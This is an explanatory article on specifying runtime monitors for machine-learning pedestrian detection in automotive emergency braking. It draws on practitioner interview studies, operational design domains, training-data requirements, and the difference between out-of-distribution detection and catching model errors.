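# Specifying runtime monitors for machine-learning components in driver assistance and automated driving

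## What a runtime monitor does in a driving function

A runtime monitor is a function that observes a machine-learning (ML) component in operation and raises an alarm when a stated condition for trusting that component no longer holds. The ML component is the part of a driving function whose behaviour was learned from data. Engineers collected labelled examples, and a training procedure adjusted the component's internal numbers until its outputs matched the labels. Nobody wrote down the resulting rule. Cars use ML components mainly for perception, which turns camera, radar or lidar signals into a list of what is on the road. This list is sometimes wrong, and the brakes act on it anyway, so engineers add a monitor.

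### An example car

Automatic emergency braking is a compact example of the problem. Under the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) regulation for passenger cars and vans, the system must detect a possible forward collision, warn the driver, and brake if the driver does not respond. The United States adopted a comparable standard, FMVSS 127, in 2024. It covers pedestrians by day and at night (Fleet Maintenance, *NHTSA finalizes emergency braking rule for cars and light trucks*, 2024), and carmakers were to comply by September 2029. Litigation and a regulatory freeze have since made it uncertain whether the rule will take effect, and in what form (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026).

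The example here is a car with pedestrian emergency braking. It has one front camera that records 30 frames a second, and it drives in cities at up to 50 km/h, by day and by night. A single camera is a simplification, though *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) also limits its analysis to cameras because they are central to many automated driving systems. At 50 km/h the car covers 13.9 m a second, or about 46 cm from one frame to the next. The example includes night driving because it remains a concern. In September 2025 Germany proposed pedestrian braking in the dark as a topic for the responsible UN working party, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for improvements to the AEBS Regulations* (2025).

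SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian braking demonstrator, is a useful comparison. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) documents it down to individual requirements. SMIRK exists only in a simulator and works in clear daylight on rural roads, at up to 70 km/h and 10 frames a second, with a radar as well as a camera. Its performance figures therefore do not apply to a city at night, but its structure largely does.

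### One frame, from lens to brakes

The camera exposes its sensor and stores the image as a grid of numbers. Software may first remove noise or reduce the precision of those numbers. The image then enters the ML component. In SMIRK, this is a YOLO ("you only look once") network, which divides the image into cells and computes, for each cell, candidate boxes that may contain an object. Each box has a confidence score, which need not equal the probability that the box is right. Where boxes overlap, post-processing removes those with lower scores, and SMIRK also drops any box that scores below 0.448. The output is a short list of boxes marked as pedestrians.

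A tracker links the boxes from successive frames so the software can estimate where a person is heading and how fast the gap to the car is closing. Distance divided by closing speed gives the time to collision. If that time is short enough and the two paths meet, the function brakes. SMIRK starts examining an object once the time to collision falls below 4 seconds. For the example car at 50 km/h and a person standing still, this happens when the person is 56 m away, 120 frames before impact.

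SMIRK instead detects an object with radar first, then uses the camera image to determine whether it is a pedestrian. The example car has no radar to back up its camera, so a pedestrian the network misses never enters the signal path, and later components cannot correct the error.

*Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) lists four ways in which the output for a single image can be wrong. The network can miss an object, report one that is not there, assign the wrong class (such as labelling a pedestrian as a car), or draw the box too large or too small. Late detection makes each of these errors worse, because the car keeps moving in the meantime. Safety engineers call the time from a fault to a possible hazardous event, if nothing intervenes, the fault tolerant time interval (FTTI). Detection and reaction together must take no longer than this interval.

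### Where a monitor can observe

*Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021) sorts monitors by whether they check the network's input, inner values or output. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) adds comparison with other sensors. A monitor can also check the processor for hardware faults. Cheng and colleagues leave these faults to the established methods of ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, but someone must still specify that check for the example car.

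| Observation point | What the monitor reads | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The camera image before the network processes it: brightness, noise, water on the lens | Gives little information on how this particular network will respond |
| Inner values | Activations, the intermediate numbers inside the network | No agreed guideline on which layer to read; can cost much computing time |
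| Output | Boxes, classes and scores, and their consistency from frame to frame | Holds less detail than the inner layers and needs context |
| Other sensors | Radar, lidar or a second camera covering the same scene | Needs hardware that the example car lacks; helps with geometry more than with meaning |
| Processor timing | Whether a fresh result arrives every 33 ms | Blind to a wrong result that arrives on time |

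SMIRK's monitor, which Borg and colleagues call a safety cage, works at two of these places. One part compares the image with the training data, and another applies common-sense rules to the detection, such as that pedestrians do not fly. The cage runs only after the detector has reported a pedestrian, so it can block a brake command but never cause one. It therefore protects against braking for false detections but does not help when the detector misses a pedestrian. Once the cage rejects an object, the object stays rejected in all later frames, so one false alarm (an alarm raised when the output could be trusted) on a real person cancels the braking for the rest of the encounter.

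### Why learned behaviour needs a different monitor

Safety monitors are older than machine learning. For a mobile robot in a factory, engineers start with the objective that the robot must not collide with a human, and turn it into a check that compares the braking distance with the distance to any obstacle a laser senses. Ferreira and colleagues use this case to show why such a check is not enough for a car. A laser signal does not distinguish pedestrians from moving vehicles, but a pedestrian calls for a full stop and a vehicle perhaps only for a slight deceleration. A car that stopped for everything would be nearly useless. A rule on raw pixels would not solve the problem, because no condition on individual colour values is equivalent to "a person is crossing".

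In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) observe that engineers mostly turn to ML because they cannot fully specify the domain in which the system will operate. Whoever specifies the monitor must therefore also work without a full specification of that domain. The paper's test case is runway detection for landing aircraft.

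The car also has no ground truth while it drives. A conventional monitor can often measure the state it has to check, but no instrument on board can confirm whether a pedestrian is there. A perception monitor therefore has to rely on indirect signs: disagreement with a second sensor, a result that contradicts physics or other domain knowledge, a detection that flickers from frame to frame, or an unusual pattern inside the network. The network's confidence score is a poor substitute for these signs. Cheng and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and then fed them pictures of clothing. Of 10,000 such pictures, around 4,000 were classified as a digit with a score between 0.95 and 1.

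An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the data on which the component was trained. A picture of a shirt given to a digit recogniser is an extreme example. A model error is a wrong output, whether or not the input resembles the training data. Ferreira and colleagues insist on this distinction because some unfamiliar inputs are harmless and some familiar ones produce errors.

### The design domain, the data and the requirement

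Engineers can't specify the right output for every image, but they can specify the conditions under which the function should work. These conditions (roads, weather, light, speed, traffic) form its operational design domain, or ODD. As *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) describes, development teams derive design requirements, test scenarios and risk analyses from the ODD, often with a taxonomy that branches from general concepts to specific features, such as the one in ISO 34503. SMIRK's ODD is deliberately narrow: a single-lane asphalt road between green fields, clear weather, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. "City streets up to 50 km/h, day and night" is only the outline of an ODD, because it doesn't specify, for instance, how much rain the function must handle.

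The ODD affects the network only through data. A training-data requirement specifies what the ML component's training data must contain, in what amounts and of what quality. For SMIRK, the data must include crossing pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 m, and pedestrian paces from standing still to running at 15 km/h. Such requirements are meant to ensure variety, the spread of the data over the conditions and objects that matter. They also need a completeness criterion, a rule for deciding when the team has collected enough of each kind of data. Borg and colleagues took many of their requirements from earlier work and replaced the word "sufficient" to make them more specific.

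Even carefully collected training data leave gaps. The trained model only approximates the ODD, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out, so a situation can lie inside the ODD but outside what the network learned. An example is a pedestrian in winter clothes when the detector was trained on summer data. A monitor that checked only speed and weather would not flag that case. In *Challenges in Specifying Safety-Critical Systems with AI-Components*, a master's thesis on emergency braking with a camera and a neural network, Malleswaran and Dinakaran (2022) conclude that engineers have to understand the requirements on the data before they can set goals for monitoring incoming data.

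A requirement states what must hold, and a design states how engineers achieve it. SMIRK requires the component to reject false positive input that does not resemble the training data. The design uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image and rebuilds it. If the rebuilt image differs from the original by more than a threshold of 0.004 (mean squared error), the monitor treats the input as out-of-distribution. Borg and colleagues switched this check off for objects nearer than 10 m, where they found its results highly unreliable, but the requirement contains no such exception. Stating the requirement separately from the design is what lets a reader see that the design does not fully meet it.

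### What an alarm has to achieve

*Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2019) distinguishes monitors that only report a violation from those that enforce correct behaviour or restore it. A monitor that intervenes can switch to a simpler controller, use a backup sensor, repair the image (for example, by removing haze), hand over to the driver or brake. Ferreira and colleagues note that simple controllers which need no ML are hard to build for camera-based driving, so the usual choice is between handing over and braking. Handing over is dangerous when the driver has only seconds to react, and an emergency stop may be dangerous on a motorway. The safe state is the condition that the vehicle or function enters after an alarm, and which condition counts as safe depends on who is driving.

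In driver assistance a human drives or supervises throughout. SMIRK is at Level 1 of the SAE scale of driving automation, where the system controls either steering or speed, in this case only braking. Its hazard analysis rates a missed pedestrian as very severe but highly controllable, since the driver can still brake. Ghost braking is also severe, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. (Such ratings help determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, the grade from A to D that ISO 26262 gives a safety requirement according to the risk behind it.) By this analysis, an alarm does its job if it prevents braking and the car informs the driver. The US rule, in the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), requires the vehicle to detect malfunctions that reduce braking performance below the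 minimum, including those caused solely by an obstructed sensor, and to notify the driver. The weakness in relying on the driver is that emergency braking exists for the moments when the driver does not react.

Automated driving removes even that assumption, because no human may be ready to respond to a warning and take over. According to *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025), when the system can no longer meet the demands of its ODD, the fallback is a safety driver, if there is one, or a minimal risk manoeuvre, often a controlled slowing down. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) considers automated trucks running between freight hubs. Its safety argument needs separate support for three claims: that the truck classifies conditions such as heavy snowfall correctly, that it recognises when they take it out of its ODD, and that this recognition starts the manoeuvre. The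 first claim fails if there is a missed detection, meaning that the condition is present but no alarm is raised. The truck then drives on in a state for which nobody has shown that it can still stop safely. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) acknowledges that after a further fault the outcome could be a matter of luck.

False alarms cause problems in both driver assistance and automated driving. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) compared perception monitors and found that several raised so many false alarms that the driving function would frequently disengage and return control to the driver.

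### Monitoring the car and monitoring the fleet

Carmakers also use monitoring to improve the model later. Ferreira and colleagues say that a common industry strategy is to store huge numbers of frames on the road, label them later and retrain the model. Malleswaran and Dinakaran also count updating the model among the uses of runtime monitoring. Practitioners do not all mean the same thing by the term.

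If low sun washes out the image as the example car nears a crossing, the in-vehicle monitor has a fraction of a second to raise an alarm, and the alarm has to change what the car does. Fleet monitoring can upload the same frame that evening, and weeks later a data team may find that low sun is rare in the training set and request more images of it. One alarm can serve both purposes, since frames that the in-vehicle monitor flags are good candidates for storage. But fleet monitoring can lose half of those frames and still improve the next model, while a person at the crossing depends on the monitor in that car.

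## What practitioners say makes these requirements hard to write

In 2022, for their master's thesis, Malleswaran and Dinakaran held ten interviews with engineers about how they specify training data and runtime monitors. Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the same interviews in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, with the two students as co-authors. The interviewees had trouble saying what a monitor should check. Much of this trouble seems to start earlier, with imprecise training-data requirements and with important information left unsaid in conversations between companies.

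### Ten interviews at five companies

The researchers, based at Chalmers and the University of Gothenburg, recruited interviewees from a global telecommunications company, a carmaker, a developer of automated driving, a maker of industrial cameras and a Swedish firm that optimises deep learning for connected devices. Each company had to work with both machine learning and safety-critical systems. The interviewees included a functional safety manager, a requirements engineer, a data scientist, a function owner (who mediates between the customer and developers), several developers and two academics who had worked in industry. Each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes and covered the choice of training data, then machine learning in critical systems, then monitoring.

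The researchers coded the transcripts, labelling passages so that similar remarks could be grouped. In the first cycle, the two interviewers independently marked passages relevant to the research questions, compared their choices and named the recurring topics. This produced 117 statements about training data and 77 about monitors. In a focus group, thirteen researchers from industry and academia discussed the draft themes and identified three more. In the second cycle, two other team members assigned the statements to themes, so that the interviewers were not confirming their own first reading. The team also checked its interpretation with some interviewees.

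It ended with 17 themes in six groups. Eight themes concern training data and twelve concern monitors, with three counted under both. (The text of the conference paper gives 13 for monitors, but that would make 18 in all.)

Heyn and colleagues asked a contact at each company to propose interviewees and chose them for variety. This is a good way to find out what kinds of difficulty exist, but it can't show how common they are, so "five of ten interviewees" doesn't mean half the industry. Three of the five companies do their main business outside cars, and readers can't exclude those companies' answers because the researchers don't say which interviewee worked where. Not every practitioner had much experience to draw on, either; one told Malleswaran and Dinakaran that their team had not got far enough with runtime monitoring to use any metrics for it.

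### What the interviewees could not pin down

| Group | Themes | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Missing guidelines for data selection | Selection disconnected from requirements; undocumented habits; unclear completeness criteria; no measure of variety | Data and monitors |
| Unclear design domain | Domain depends on the available data; uncertain context | Data |
| Missing conditions for runtime checks | Unclear metrics or limits; unclear meaning of confidence | Monitors |
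| Lack of explainability | No access to the model's inner states; no failure models; supplier secrecy | Monitors |
| Overhead of monitoring | Limited computing resources; timing; fewer correct detections | Monitors |
| Unsuitable safety standards | Focus on process; no guidance on probabilistic effects in software; safety argued through the monitor alone | Data and monitors |

Six of the ten interviewees said that requirements on data variety and criteria for completeness were missing, which left data selection disconnected from the requirements it should serve. One recalled an instruction to collect data in varying weather and asked, "What does that mean?" Another wanted to know how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. Four reported a lack of guidelines or processes for choosing data, and selection followed unwritten habits instead.

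Malleswaran and Dinakaran pressed one interviewee for a measure of variety. He suggested entropy, a statistic that is high when data spread evenly over many categories, but admitted, "I don't really have an answer." He thought the parties to a project would have to negotiate a measure. They would still have to negotiate if they used entropy, because someone has to choose the categories first. For example, images of pedestrians could be spread evenly over the hours of the day while every person in them wore summer clothes. Collecting everything would not solve the problem either, because, as the same interviewee pointed out, a one-gigabit connection cannot carry the raw data from a test vehicle to the data centre. He described the task as an optimisation to get both the right variety and the right amount of data.

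Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues (2023) found the same gap in a separate set of interviews for *Automotive Perception Software Development*. Between December 2021 and April 2022 they spoke with 19 people from three carmakers, a supplier and an annotation company, which labels images for others. An interviewee from the annotation side asked how anyone could categorise the possible appearances of children near a road, to tell whether the data included enough variety of children as well as enough children. When practitioners at a later workshop voted on which issues mattered most, variation in the data beat its correctness by about five votes to two, with 46 votes spread over 19 topics.

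Variety is defined relative to an ODD, and three of the ten interviewees said that theirs was unclear. Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues (2022) had interviewed 13 people about this slightly earlier for *Setting AI in context*, most of them at carmakers and Tier 1 suppliers (companies that sell directly to carmakers). All 13 accepted the standard SAE definition of an ODD, and all said that the industry had no standard format for writing one down. Their processes for developing an ODD also differed. One said they started from the use case, explored where it occurs and derived the ODD from that. Another started with a first ODD, derived use cases from it and adjusted both until they fitted. Most wanted a further domain described beyond the ODD, where the function performs less well but is still safe.

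That last wish matters for monitors because a monitor for the example car that raises an alarm at the edge of the ODD needs one boundary, whereas one that first limits the function and disables it only later needs two. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) lists detecting an ODD exit among the difficulties, since someone has to specify which conditions to detect and how accurately. It draws on the same 19 people as the annotation study. One of them, a system safety engineer, described the ODD as something that emerges during development: the team finds an event that triggers unsafe behaviour, adds a limitation to the function, and repeats this until the remaining events are acceptable. The monitor's boundary therefore keeps changing until late in the project.

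Five of the ten interviewees in the thesis had trouble defining metrics for runtime checks. The interviewees named plenty of conditions to check, such as dirt or a blockage on the sensor, a badly positioned sensor, noise beyond the assumed limits and a camera that loses pixels with age, but nearly all of these concern the sensor. They had fewer suggestions for checking the network's output: an object that changes from pedestrian to cyclist, a comparison between two models, and above all the confidence score. One interviewee asked which score it would take to be sure of a correct classification. Another called confidence really important and then asked what could actually go wrong. An interviewee in the annotation study said that his team uses uncertainty estimates computed from the model's outputs to decide which data to collect next. A vague score is tolerable there because a poor choice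 wastes some labelling effort, but engineers need to know what the score means before a monitor can use it to disable the brakes.

A monitor also uses computing capacity and can stop the function from acting when it should. The computers in a car have little capacity to spare, and one interviewee wanted the monitor to use very little memory and computation, perhaps on a separate device. To limit cost, the monitor would then be much smaller than the network it checks. An interviewee worried that passing each detection through such a monitor lowers the true positive rate, the share of real objects that the system reports. If the network finds 98 of 100 pedestrians and the monitor lets through 95% of those detections, the function brakes for about 93. Another researcher noted that the safe state for emergency braking usually means that the system is unavailable, so a monitor that is too strict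 switches off the function it is meant to protect.

Five interviewees found little help in the safety standards their companies used. ISO 26262 gave acceptable hourly rates for hardware faults and ways to achieve them, but no comparable rates for software, where it regulates the development process. The interviews took place in 2022, before ISO/PAS 8800 on AI in road vehicles was published. Because there was no accepted way to argue that the network itself is safe, some companies based their whole safety argument on a conventional monitor. One interviewee objected that safety then depended on the monitor instead of the model, when it should depend on both together. This approach also means that engineers have to protect the monitor's memory and communication from anything the network does, because the monitor has an ASIL grade and the network may not.

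### What customers and suppliers leave unsaid

Five of the ten interviewees said that data requirements lack clarity. Malleswaran and Dinakaran discuss this at greater length than the later paper does, and they attribute much of it to communication. A function owner for driver assistance explained that customers answer only the question an engineer asks. A question about a cat gets a different answer from one about a black cat, and nobody will mention how a black cat differs from a grey one unless the engineer asks.

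According to the thesis, suppliers similarly work only from the conditions the customer has defined. Because of these two habits, a condition that neither side mentions never becomes a requirement. Suppose the carmaker in the running example orders a detector for adults and children, by day and at night. The supplier asks about distances and walking speeds and gets clear answers, but neither side mentions children on scooters. The training data will contain hardly any, and the monitor's specification will omit them too, because its author worked from the same list of conditions.

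One interviewee described a better routine, in which suppliers ask the customer for a first analysis of data from test vehicles and simulations. The analysis shows where the network has too little information, and the two sides can use these gaps to draft a short list of realistic requirements. This reveals some conditions that conversation alone would have missed, but only if the test vehicles encountered them.

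These interviewees were also split between monitoring the car and monitoring the fleet. One took "runtime monitoring" to mean checking that sensor noise stays within the limits the designers assumed. The function owner took it to mean finding weak areas and critical cases to train the model on. The coordinator of the research project behind the study, an EU programme on efficient deep learning, saw it mainly as a way to gather more training data and was interested only in exceptional events. Others spoke of obtaining ground truth, making sure every software module finishes on time, or having a car assess its own capabilities because it can no longer rely on the driver.

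Each of these activities is reasonable, but they lead to different products. If the carmaker's contract requires only "runtime monitoring of the pedestrian detector", the supplier could satisfy it with a timer or with a recorder that stores unusual frames for the data team. Neither would raise an alarm when the network misses a pedestrian, and the two companies could go months without noticing that they understood the requirement differently.

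In the larger group of 19 interviewees, a supplier told Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues that customers usually hand over very abstract requirements, such as that he should "never miss a single pedestrian, ever". He breaks these down until each component has a feasible target. Habibullah and colleagues found that this works tolerably well down to the level of system accuracy, but becomes much harder after that. One interviewee could estimate the required accuracy from the function, but could not say how precisely annotators had to draw their boxes, because that depends on how the software works. The developers would have to translate the requirement again, and things easily get lost in so many translations.

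Clear wording is not enough. Two interviewees had received requirements that were precise and well written but impossible to meet, in one case because of the data the client then supplied. Another, who worked on image quality, could set objective requirements for sharpness but found that sharpness did not translate linearly into the ML component's performance. An input monitor on the example car could therefore measure sharpness perfectly and still be a poor predictor of whether the network will detect the pedestrian.

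Annotators also have to guess what a specification means. One interviewee reported that hundreds of annotators had interpreted the same specification differently, so the same type of object was labelled with different classes in different images. In the workshop vote on annotation, consistency received the most votes and pixel precision received none. If some annotators label a person pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian and others as a cyclist, the trained network may well alternate between the two classes. A monitor that treats such alternation as a warning sign will then raise alarms because the annotators disagreed.

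More recent papers study annotation itself. *RE for AI in Practice* (2025) is based on 14 interviews at six companies, and *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) traces errors from the labels through the model to the system's final decisions. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) describes industrial practice as still marked by ambiguity, inconsistency and limited resources. It also cites a taxonomy of 18 recurring annotation errors, which practitioners regard as a catalogue of failure modes for diagnosing perception faults. The ten interviewees had no similar catalogue for the network trained on the labels.

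### How one gap leads to another

Heyn and colleagues looked for links between the 17 themes. In one chain of links, suppliers protect their networks as intellectual property, so a carmaker's engineers see only the inputs and outputs and cannot build a failure model, which describes how a fault in one part of the software spreads until the system fails. For conventional software, engineers build one by dividing the program into components and asking how each can go wrong. One interviewee said that without a failure model, nobody knows whether wrong behaviour came from classification, planning or execution. The researchers conclude that without insight into the network's state, engineers also cannot relate its confidence score to its actual performance.

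A carmaker can check a network's confidence scores without access to its inner states. With a set of labelled test images, it can group the detections by score and count how many in each group were right. But the supplier's secrecy hides which images were used for training, and the scores will look better than they should if the test includes any of them. Failure models would be hard to write even if the supplier opened its files, because, as an interviewee told Malleswaran and Dinakaran, one can measure a neural network's performance but cannot explain or reason about its behaviour.

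The evidence for the secrecy chain is also thin. The researchers inferred it from the wording of the interviews and support it with two remarks they attribute to the same participant in interview F, that a neural network is a black box in itself and that the supplier does not want to reveal the details. But interview F was with function developers and a test engineer, so more than one person was speaking. The thesis attributes the first remark to a simulation engineer and F's remark about the second opinion to a principal engineer. One person may have held both views about the black box, but it is safer to read the chain as a plausible hypothesis from people who know the field.

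There is better evidence that suppliers restrict access. A safety engineer told Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues that a carmaker can normally see a supplier's development details only in joint on-site reviews. Another interviewee said his company had chosen its suppliers partly for the chance of an open dialogue, rather than simply taking the cheapest or most accurate. He wanted to be able to make changes without negotiating commercially each time.

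The other chain begins with the undocumented habits of data selection. If nobody recorded why the team collected its images, the team has no completeness criterion to tell it when it has enough. Without that criterion or a measure of variety, it also cannot state what the training data cover, so a monitor meant to warn of situations outside that coverage has no condition to check. Suppose the team for the example car has recorded all its night images on roads around its test site, and no document mentions that these roads all have street lamps. The author of the monitor's specification reads that the data include night driving and has no reason to ask for an alarm on an unlit street.

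This chain seems more convincing, at least for monitors that compare the present situation with the training data. Some other monitors, such as those that check that a new result arrives every 33 ms or that nothing covers the lens, need no measure of variety. The researchers add that the dependence also runs the other way, because a monitor that collects new training data can hardly pick out the useful frames if nobody has said what variety the data lack.

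An interviewee in the thesis gave an example of the same dependence. He said that a person detector trained only on people from Europe would be unacceptable elsewhere, and that ordinary differences of geography and population belong in the original design. When a team forgets them, it adds runtime checks later, and the monitor has to catch cases that a training-data requirement should have covered. The people who specify the monitor are the same people who overlooked those cases. Heyn and colleagues' recommendations address such causes, beginning with less restrictive secrecy. They later extended the study by mapping the challenges onto an architecture framework from an earlier study and by surveying six experts.

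### How far other interviews bear this out

In all the studies, practitioners struggle to delimit the design domain or to describe the data it requires, and several complain that requirements arrive from customers in a form that developers cannot use. This agreement is weaker evidence than the number of papers suggests, because the studies are not fully independent. Heyn and Knauss co-wrote all four studies from 2022 and 2023, and two of those report on the same 19 people. *Setting AI in context* had a co-author employed by Veoneer, the supplier that hosted the thesis. Most of the interviewees worked in or around the Swedish car industry, although *Setting AI in context* also included carmakers from China and Japan. Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues argue that the Swedish industry represents the rest of the world fairly well because its companies have international owners and subsidiaries.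 They may be right, but they offer this as an opinion.

The other studies also contain little about monitors themselves. They support the complaints about data, design domains and communication, which make up much of what the ten interviewees reported. The ten interviews are almost the only source on the meaning of confidence scores and the loss of correct detections. A carmaker that wants to know whether its own teams have these problems would do better to ask them than to rely on the published counts.

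In *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) study what happens to requirements after they are written. They interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers between March and June 2025, again mostly around the Swedish industry. They use the term "requirements debt" for what builds up when engineers retrain the model or change a sensor without updating the documents, and unfinished checks accumulate. Test programmes also change. One interviewee recalled that at first there was only Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, whereas now individual countries fine-tune the tests. Saeeda and Abraham also name fragmented ownership and delayed communication among the causes, which fits what the function owner said about cats three years earlier.

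The researchers asked specifically about evolving requirements, so their interviewees could be expected to describe them. They also argue that the debt leads to more false positives and more overlooked objects, but they measured neither. The mechanism is still easy to recognise in the running example. An ML engineer told them that a new model version is allowed to get worse in some respect if something more important improves. Suppose an update detects more children in daylight but slightly fewer people in dark clothes at night. The data team may have good reasons to accept that trade-off. But if the monitor's author chose its conditions to cover the old version's weak spots, someone has to tell that author about the trade-off before the update reaches the car.

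## Deciding what the monitor must detect

The interviewees could name many things a monitor might check, but they had trouble saying which mattered. Engineers can decide this by working back from an accident through its causes. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) uses a cause tree for this, a diagram with the accident at the top and its possible causes branching out below. The paper's case is a car that offers hands-off driving on the wrong road, but the method also suits the example car.

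### From the hazard to a list of targets

Suppose a pedestrian is in the car's path and the car does not brake. If the brakes and the conventional software are working, the tracker never confirmed a pedestrian on a collision course. The network either produced no bounding box, produced boxes too erratic to join into a path, or produced them too late.

A missing bounding box can have several causes. The camera may have delivered a poor image. The image may be sharp but show a situation the function was not designed for. The function may be designed for the situation, but the training data may not include it. Or the training data may include hundreds of similar scenes, and the network still gets this one wrong. Each of these causes becomes a detection target, a condition the monitor must detect.

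| Detection target | Case in the example car | Why the brakes stay off | What the monitor needs for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked or degraded sensor | Mud covers part of the lens | The pedestrian is missing from the image or too faint | Limits for a usable image |
| Departure from the ODD | The car meets heavier snow than the design allows | Nobody showed that the function works here | A written ODD, and signals such as speed, position and weather |
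| Out-of-distribution input | The street has no lamps, but every night image in the training data shows a lit street | The network had no examples to learn from | A record of what the training data contain |
| Model error on familiar input | An adult crosses an ordinary lit street and the network returns no box | The network is wrong for no visible reason | Signs in the network or its output that tend to accompany errors |
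| Contradictory output | A box appears, vanishes for three frames and returns as a cyclist | The tracker cannot establish a path | Earlier frames, rules about how people move, or a second sensor |
| Late or missing computation | No fresh result arrives within 33 ms | The function acts on an old position or none | A clock |

The last column lists what a project must have before anyone can write the monitor. A clock is easy to provide, but many of the interviewees lacked a precise ODD and a record of the training data. To detect contradictory output, the example car can only compare successive frames, because it has no second sensor. This check won't find the worst case, in which the network misses a person in every frame, because the output is then consistent.

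Some branches of the tree give the monitor nothing to detect. If a parked van hides a pedestrian until she is 5 m away, the car may hit her even though every component works as designed, so an alarm about the network would be false. The designers have to lower the car's speed near parked vehicles or justify the remaining risk.

The list also depends on the hazard at the top of the tree. If the hazard is braking when no one is there, the causes include bounding boxes around shadows and posters, and an alarm that blocks the brake command helps. As SMIRK's safety cage illustrates, blocking the command is useless when the network has failed to detect a person. The specification should therefore name the hazard next to each target, or a later reader may attach the wrong reaction to the alarm.

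One frame can meet several targets at once. Low sun may degrade the image, exceed the light conditions in the ODD and be rare in the training data. Dario and colleagues found that these boundaries did not coincide in their work on runway detection, although engineers often hope they will. Only 64% of the 12,212 images in a public synthetic training set were inside their ODD, and they removed the rest before training. Their ODD also required clear daylight and a fully visible runway, but the monitor checked only the aircraft's position and attitude because the images came with no weather data. A car project can have the same problem if its ODD mentions fog but no signal in the car indicates it.

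### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Recognising out-of-distribution inputs is a different task from catching errors, yet researchers often test a monitor on the first and then recommend it for the second. Four cases from the example car show the difference.

| | The output is right | The output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | A woman crosses a lit street at dusk, and the network draws a box around her | A man crosses a similar lit street, and the network returns no box |
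| **Unfamiliar input** | A child crosses on a scooter. The training data contain hardly any scooters, but the network reports a pedestrian | Someone in dark clothes crosses a street without lamps, and the network misses them |

A perfect detector of out-of-distribution inputs would raise an alarm for the child and the person in dark clothes, but not for the man on the lit street, whom the car is about to hit. A perfect detector of model errors would raise an alarm for the man and the person in dark clothes, but not for the child, whom the model detected correctly.

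Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that engineers should judge a monitor by the network errors it catches. They define a network's scope as the set of inputs it answers correctly. An ideal monitor accepts every input in this set and rejects all others, which they call "out-of-model-scope". Scope depends on the particular network, whereas whether an input is out-of-distribution depends only on the data. Retraining changes the scope, so a monitor that suited the old version needs to be tested again.

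They also object that nobody can draw the boundary of the training distribution. In one of their examples, a network classifies small photographs of animals and vehicles with 93.7% accuracy. Brightening the photographs by factors of two, three and four lowers accuracy to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%, respectively. None of these steps marks the point where a photograph stops resembling the training data. It is much easier to establish whether the network classified a photograph correctly, at least in a test with labels.

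In their main experiment, Guérin and colleagues paired each of three collections of small images with nine sets of unfamiliar ones. Three sets showed kinds of object the network had not been trained on, three contained ordinary images with altered brightness, blur or pixelation, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to fool the network. Using two network designs gave 54 test cases. Because the researchers knew which images were unfamiliar, they could simulate a detector that identified them perfectly. In most of the cases with unknown objects, this detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors. It did worse on altered and attacked images, where it also rejected many correct answers.

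In a comparison of six real monitors, the ranking depended on what they were meant to detect. Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of the network's errors but was not the best at recognising unfamiliar pictures. A supplier that chose a monitor from published out-of-distribution scores could therefore pick the wrong one.

The 7% figure does not carry over to driving, because it depends on how many unfamiliar pictures the researchers mixed into the test, and most frames on the road are familiar. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 frames are unfamiliar, and that the network gets half of those and 1% of the rest wrong. Then 990 of its 1,490 errors fall on familiar frames, so even a perfect out-of-distribution detector would miss about two thirds of the errors. The network in the experiments also assigned a single class to each picture, so the results do not cover errors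 such as overlooking a pedestrian in a crowded street.

Later work has mostly accepted the distinction. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, counts a monitor as good if it rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, wherever the inputs come from. It adds that networks usually misclassify some of their own training data. Guérin and colleagues had found 127 misclassified pictures in a training set of 50,000. Leaving such pictures out takes almost no extra work, and when they did so while building a simple version of Outside-the-Box, the share of errors it caught rose slightly, from 75% to 77%, with little change in its false alarms.

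Dario and colleagues, including Guérin, reinstated out-of-distribution inputs as a separate detection target. They count an input that lies within the ODD but outside the training distribution as a threat even if the network handles it correctly, and they defend this as a precaution. They also reserve the name "out-of-distribution monitor" for monitors that examine only the input. An unusual pattern inside the network can come from an unusual image or from the network misreading an ordinary one, and the pattern alone is not enough to distinguish the two. By this definition, many published out-of-distribution detectors are detectors of model errors.

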